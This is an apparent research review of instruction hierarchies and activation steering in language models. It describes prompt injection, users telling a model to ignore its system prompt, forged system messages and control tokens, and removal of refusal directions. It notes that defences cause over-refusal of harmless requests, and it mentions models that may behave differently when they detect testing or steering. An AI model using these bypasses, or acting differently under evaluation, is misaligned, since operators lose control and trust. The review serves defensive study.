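The model receives the system prompt and the user's text in the same sequence of tokens, and nothing in the architecture forces it to follow the operator's instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives this as the common explanation for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an input take over the model's behaviour. Special tokens mark where each message starts and whose it is, but the model has to learn from training how these markers should affect its behaviour.

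Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the way language models treat instructions to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's system message first, the user's messages second and text from tools last. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed.

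Wallace and colleagues trained a model to prioritise system messages over user messages, and user messages over third-party text such as web pages. This improved robustness by up to 63 per cent on attacks like those in training. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30 per cent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model became more likely to refuse harmless requests on two tests designed to resemble attacks. Describing the same ranking in the system message worked much less well than training. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still succeed against the trained model.

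OpenAI has since added a rank for developers. The current order is system, developer, user, tool, according to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026). If a developer tells a maths tutor not to give answers away and a user asks for just the answer, the model should offer a hint. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and C_i the set that satisfies the *i*-th instruction, counting down from the highest rank. Then

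B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if any response satisfies both, and B_i = B_(i−1) otherwise

Suppose the system message requires English, and the user asks first for three sentences and then for French. The model follows the first request because a three-sentence response can be in English, but ignores the second because it conflicts with the system message.

Guo and colleagues trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning on tasks simple enough for a short program to grade. A second model wrote the conflicting messages and tested them against the model as it trained, so the attacks became harder as the model improved. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so refusing everything earned a low reward.

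Training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, and its robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. In ordinary chat, its win rate against an older model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86, so the training did not strengthen every part of the ranking equally.

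### How often the system prompt wins

*Control Illusion* (2025) found that separating system and user messages did not reliably rank one above the other, even in conflicts as simple as English versus French. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. Eight open-weight models followed each instruction at least 94 per cent of the time when nothing opposed it. When the system message and the user conflicted, the models followed the system message 10 to 96 per cent of the time.

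A low figure could just mean that a model prefers whichever instruction comes last. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore also put both instructions in the user's message and calculated

authority effect = (rate of following the system message) − (rate of following the first of two instructions from the user)

The effect of placing an instruction in the system message rather than first in the user's message was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B and +0.20 for gpt-oss-20b, but −0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B, which was less likely to follow the instruction when it was in the system message. A system message that stressed its own authority raised compliance by 27 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b and made almost no difference in Llama-3.1-8B.

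Commercial models do better on average, though not uniformly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations. The models kept to the system prompt in 84.6 per cent of conflicts with the user, and to the user's task in 69.6 per cent of cases where the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output. A model that resisted one source well did not always resist the other as well. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7 per cent against users but 61.2 per cent against tools.

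Compliance also depended on the kind of rule. When users' requests conflicted with the rule, models kept to permitted topics 93.8 per cent of the time, but obeyed a ban on calling any tool only 53.2 per cent of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that reliably follows one rule will follow another.

In this benchmark, adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent. Stricter wording that also prescribed how to refuse scored 85.0 per cent. That drop is hard to interpret, because a model failed the stricter test if it kept the rule but refused in the wrong words.

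In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit from firmer wording. Adding a sentence saying that the model must always follow the constraint raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance only from 6.6 to 10.8 per cent. This may be because the sentence does not mention attempts to override the constraint, whereas the clauses in *IH-Benchmark* do. The models also differ in how much they were trained to rank instructions, but that can't fully explain the gap, because Qwen 3 235B, one of the weakest models in *IH-Benchmark*, gained 37 points from firmer wording.

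### Defending a prompt from inside the model

An operator who runs the model can also strengthen a system prompt by changing activations. Zeng and colleagues do this by editing the attention values stored in the cache. If a_t is the attention weight on token *t* and v_t is its value, a head's output becomes

output = Σ_t a_t (m_t v_t)

where m_t is above 1 for the system instruction, below 1 for the conflicting text, and 1 everywhere else. The software makes this edit once, before the answer begins, and only in heads where the conflicting text contributes more to the first predicted token than the instruction does.

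In an invented example, positive numbers favour English and negative numbers favour French. The system instruction has an attention weight of 0.2 and a value of +1, while the user's demand has a weight of 0.5 and a value of −1. Their weighted sum is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which favours French. If the software changes the values to +2 and −0.2, the sum becomes 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3, which favours English even though the user's demand still has the larger attention weight.

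On simple conflicts, the method raised compliance with the system message from 6.8 to 83.5 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Its best result was in Llama-3.1-70B, where compliance rose from 4.9 to 92.0 per cent, compared with only 31.7 per cent using the emphatic sentence.

The software has to identify which tokens contain the instruction and which contain the conflicting demand. A simpler rule for finding them usually worked almost as well, but in one setting it achieved 49 per cent compliance instead of 79. Real conversations may be harder because the conflict may not be confined to one identifiable sentence. In another test, Zeng and colleagues used the same edit to weaken an instruction attributed to a person of higher authority and strengthen the rival one, so whoever runs the model can choose which instruction the method favours.

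Balp-Straffon and colleagues added a steering vector to Llama-3.1-8B, which nearly always sides with the user when the user and the system message conflict. A probe on the activations just before the answer could predict which one the model would follow with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for a classifier that knew only the type of conflict and its wording. Steering along the average of four probe directions raised compliance with the system message from 13 to 53 per cent on four kinds of conflict, though it had no effect on two of the eight versions. Here too, a direction that separated the outcomes better was less effective for steering, raising compliance only to 16 per cent.

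### What protects a control token

A developer can reserve a control token to keep users from entering it, a protection that a system prompt lacks. If a user types the characters that represent the token, the software that splits text into tokens must either delete them or split them into ordinary tokens, which have different embeddings. If it does neither, the user's text produces the real control token, with the full effect it gained in training.

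A filter that removes control tokens from user input also has to cover documents, search results and anything else that enters the context. The refuse and respond tokens of Jain and colleagues depend on this filtering, since a user who could insert the respond token would bypass the operator's refusal threshold.

Filtering can't protect a switch written in ordinary words, such as the reasoning-effort line in gpt-oss, because a user can type the same line in their own message. Only training can teach the model to ignore it there. Web addresses used as control tokens and the trigger phrases in Gaperon have the same weakness.

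Even with a perfect filter, text that looks like a privileged message may influence the model. One test in *IH-Challenge* inserts a fake system message into lower-ranked text. Training made the model considerably more robust to this attack, even though the training data did not include it. The improvement implies that the original model sometimes treated the fake message as real. Filtering and training therefore address different failures, since the filter keeps the real token out of untrusted text and training reduces the effect of copies.

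The effect of a genuine control token depends on how firmly training tied it to the behaviour. The markers that introduce system and user messages are control tokens, and the authority effect measures part of what a model has learned about them. Gemma-3-27B's chat format has no separate system role and puts the system text in the user's message. The model's authority effect was +0.02, about what one would expect with no system marker to learn from. The Llama models have a system marker, but it gave the system message no advantage.

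A control token that is strongly tied to a behaviour is harder to override with other text in the prompt, but it also does more damage if it is forged or misplaced. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats the correct labelling of messages as a security requirement because models learn to give more weight to text under a privileged label.

Even when a control token is firmly tied to a behaviour, a user who can't change the token can use the rest of the context to make the unwanted continuation more likely. Castillo and colleagues' separate channel for control signals helped under attack, but the tokens in ordinary chat models may not have been tested in a comparable way.

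### Suppression by prompt and by vector

A steering vector isn't in the text, so no message can tell the model to disregard it. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes a vector more reliable for keeping a concept out of a model's answers. They trained each vector so that adding it would make answers with the concept more probable than answers without it, and removing its direction from the activations would do the reverse. They compared this method, which they call preference training, with training vectors only to make example answers more probable. To suppress a concept, they added the vector with a negative strength.

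The suppression score is the harmonic mean from *AxBench*, with the concept score *c* replaced by 2 − c, so an answer gets full marks if it is fluent, follows the request and avoids the concept. In the first test, the requests invited the concept but did not challenge the system prompt. In the second, the user told the model to ignore the system prompt. These are the scores for two Gemma-3 models:

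| Method | No attack, 12B | No attack, 27B | Attack, 12B | Attack, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the request | 1.297 | 1.258 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Prompt after the request | not tested | not tested | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Vector, ordinary training | 0.912 | 0.940 | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Vector, preference training | 1.035 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Prompts worked better than steering vectors, but under attack the order reversed. Prompts scored lower under attack in the larger model, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the larger model being better at following instructions, including the instruction to ignore the system prompt.

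The first test used 100 concepts from *AxBench* and the second used 20 rules about format and wording, so the drop between them doesn't measure the attack's effect alone. The comparison between methods within each test is sound.

Wu and colleagues also filled the context with example answers that broke the rule. The vector did much better than a system prompt placed before the request, but only about as well as one placed after it. Placing the prompt last helped against the examples, but it made the prompt less effective against direct commands and the model more likely to reveal it.

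*On representation steering* recommends vectors where an operator needs dependable suppression. The results support this for attacks aimed at a system prompt, the kind Wu and colleagues used. A vector cannot be contradicted, but its effect on the output still depends on everything else in the residual stream. An attacker who knew about the vector could therefore look for text that moves the activations back, as the adversarial suffix did for the refusal direction.

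### Adding refusal only where it is needed

Adding a refusal vector to every request stops most jailbreaks and also makes the model refuse harmless questions. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with one computed from the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix. Δh should be close to zero for harmless requests, so that steering has almost no effect, and close to the refusal vector *r* for harmful ones.

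Δ reads only from the null space, the directions in which the activations of harmless requests have almost no component, so its output for those requests is close to zero. It is then fitted by least squares to turn the activations of harmful requests into *r*.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, with harmless requests producing activations such as (3, 0) and (5, 0) and a harmful one producing (4, 2). The null space is the second coordinate, so Δ ignores the first coordinate and maps a 2 in the second to *r*. A new harmless request at (7, 0) receives no steering. A request at (6, 1) receives half of *r*, and whether the model refuses depends on λ.

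The table shows the average percentage of failed attacks across seven kinds of jailbreak, and the average score on four tests of harmless use.

| Model | Attacks stopped: unsteered | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer | Harmless use: unsteered | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
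| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

With the fixed vector, Llama answered only 4 per cent of a set of safe questions that sound risky. With AlphaSteer, it answered 91 per cent, about as many as without steering. With an earlier conditional steering method, all three models scored zero on both mathematics tests, apparently because the method misclassified the problems as harmful requests.

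AlphaSteer protects harmless requests more reliably than it ensures that harmful ones are refused. If an attacker disguises a harmful request so that its activation has no component in the null space, Δh is zero and the defence has no effect. This may be why AlphaSteer stopped only 63 per cent of one kind of attack on Llama, while the fixed vector stopped all of them. Sheng and colleagues also leave open whether the method works on larger models or on reasoning models, whose written reasoning can counteract a vector.

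Steering meant for another purpose can also weaken safeguards. Mishra and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which suppressing Claude 4.5's awareness of being evaluated increased unsafe behaviour, with a misalignment rate of 8 per cent in one trial.

### Recovery from steering

A model's own output can also counteract a steering vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probabilities while being steered with a vector for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant explanation while the vector was still active.

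Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered responses. About half of the restarts improved the answer, so the rate of explicit recovery was 3.8 per cent. That rate was below 1 per cent in the four smaller models, and without steering there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. The recovery rate excludes cases where the model returns to the topic without announcing it. Recovery also depends on the strength of the steering, because weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering prevents a coherent correction.

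Irrelevant text alone can prompt a model to restart its answer, so a restart doesn't require the model to detect the steering vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that began off topic, it attempted a correction in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases and nearly always succeeded. In the same test, the steered model attempted one in 2 to 3 per cent of cases and succeeded half the time, so the vector makes correction harder.

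The improvement after the restart is harder to explain by the text. With the same steering, answers improved about twice as much when they continued from the model's own correction as when they continued from an equally long on-topic passage. Setting 26 sparse autoencoder features to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, so these features contribute to restarts but don't account for most of them.

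A prompt can strengthen this resistance to steering. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised restarts to 31.7 per cent and successful recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. Recovery without the instruction is too rare to protect a model or cause an operator much trouble, but the instruction makes it frequent enough to matter. It could help against someone who tampers with activations, but it could also interfere with a vector that an operator added for safety, so the operator of a steered model should check whether the system prompt contains anything similar.

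### Detection without resistance

A model that can recognise steering might resist it better. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether a steering vector had been added and which concept it represented. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of vectors for concepts it had not met in training, up from 7.9 per cent before the fine-tuning, and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts. It never reported a vector when none had been added.

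A Gemma model trained to detect difference-in-means vectors detected other kinds only if they pointed in a similar direction, and it missed 99 per cent of vectors computed with PCA. Someone who wanted to avoid detection could therefore compute the vector with a different method.

Training models to detect steering did not help them resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the vectors succeeded more often in each than in its original version, by 4 to 25 percentage points. In Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent.

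Some of this increase reflects how success was measured. Under strong steering, the original models often wrote nonsense, which did not count as the intended wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer more often. The trained models were easier to control, but the original models' failures were not useful resistance to steering.

The fine-tuning itself also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1 per cent of them before fine-tuning and 23 per cent after. With a vector for compliance, the fine-tuned model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original, so most of that gap was already there without the vector.

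Fonseca Rivera and Africa's further explanation is that reporting a vector and writing an answer use different pathways. They found that later layers gradually turn different vectors towards a common direction, which the model uses to produce its report. This process does not subtract the vector from the activations that determine the answer. Their results still matter for safety tests, because a model that can tell when it is being steered could behave differently while being tested.

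### From internal access to text, and public weights

Mishra and colleagues warn that a successful steering attack doesn't establish that users of a hosted service could get the same result with text. They would need a message that works through the model's ordinary computation and gets past the system prompt and any filters, and the steering vector doesn't provide one.

Mishra and colleagues cite work that treats testing with text as a lower bound on what can go wrong, since a harmful prompt may exist even if a search fails to find it. Tests with access to the model's internals can reveal weaknesses that such a search misses. If a steering vector produces harmful behaviour in a hosted model, that is therefore a reason to search harder for a prompt that does the same.

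Once the weights are public, the distinction matters much less. Anyone who runs the model can leave out the system prompt, insert a reserved token, or skip the step that applies AlphaSteer or edits the cache, because the developer no longer controls the software these defences depend on. The behaviour trained into the weights remains, but removing the refusal direction can undo much of it without further training. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should treat a successful steering attack as direct evidence of what other people will be able to do with the model.
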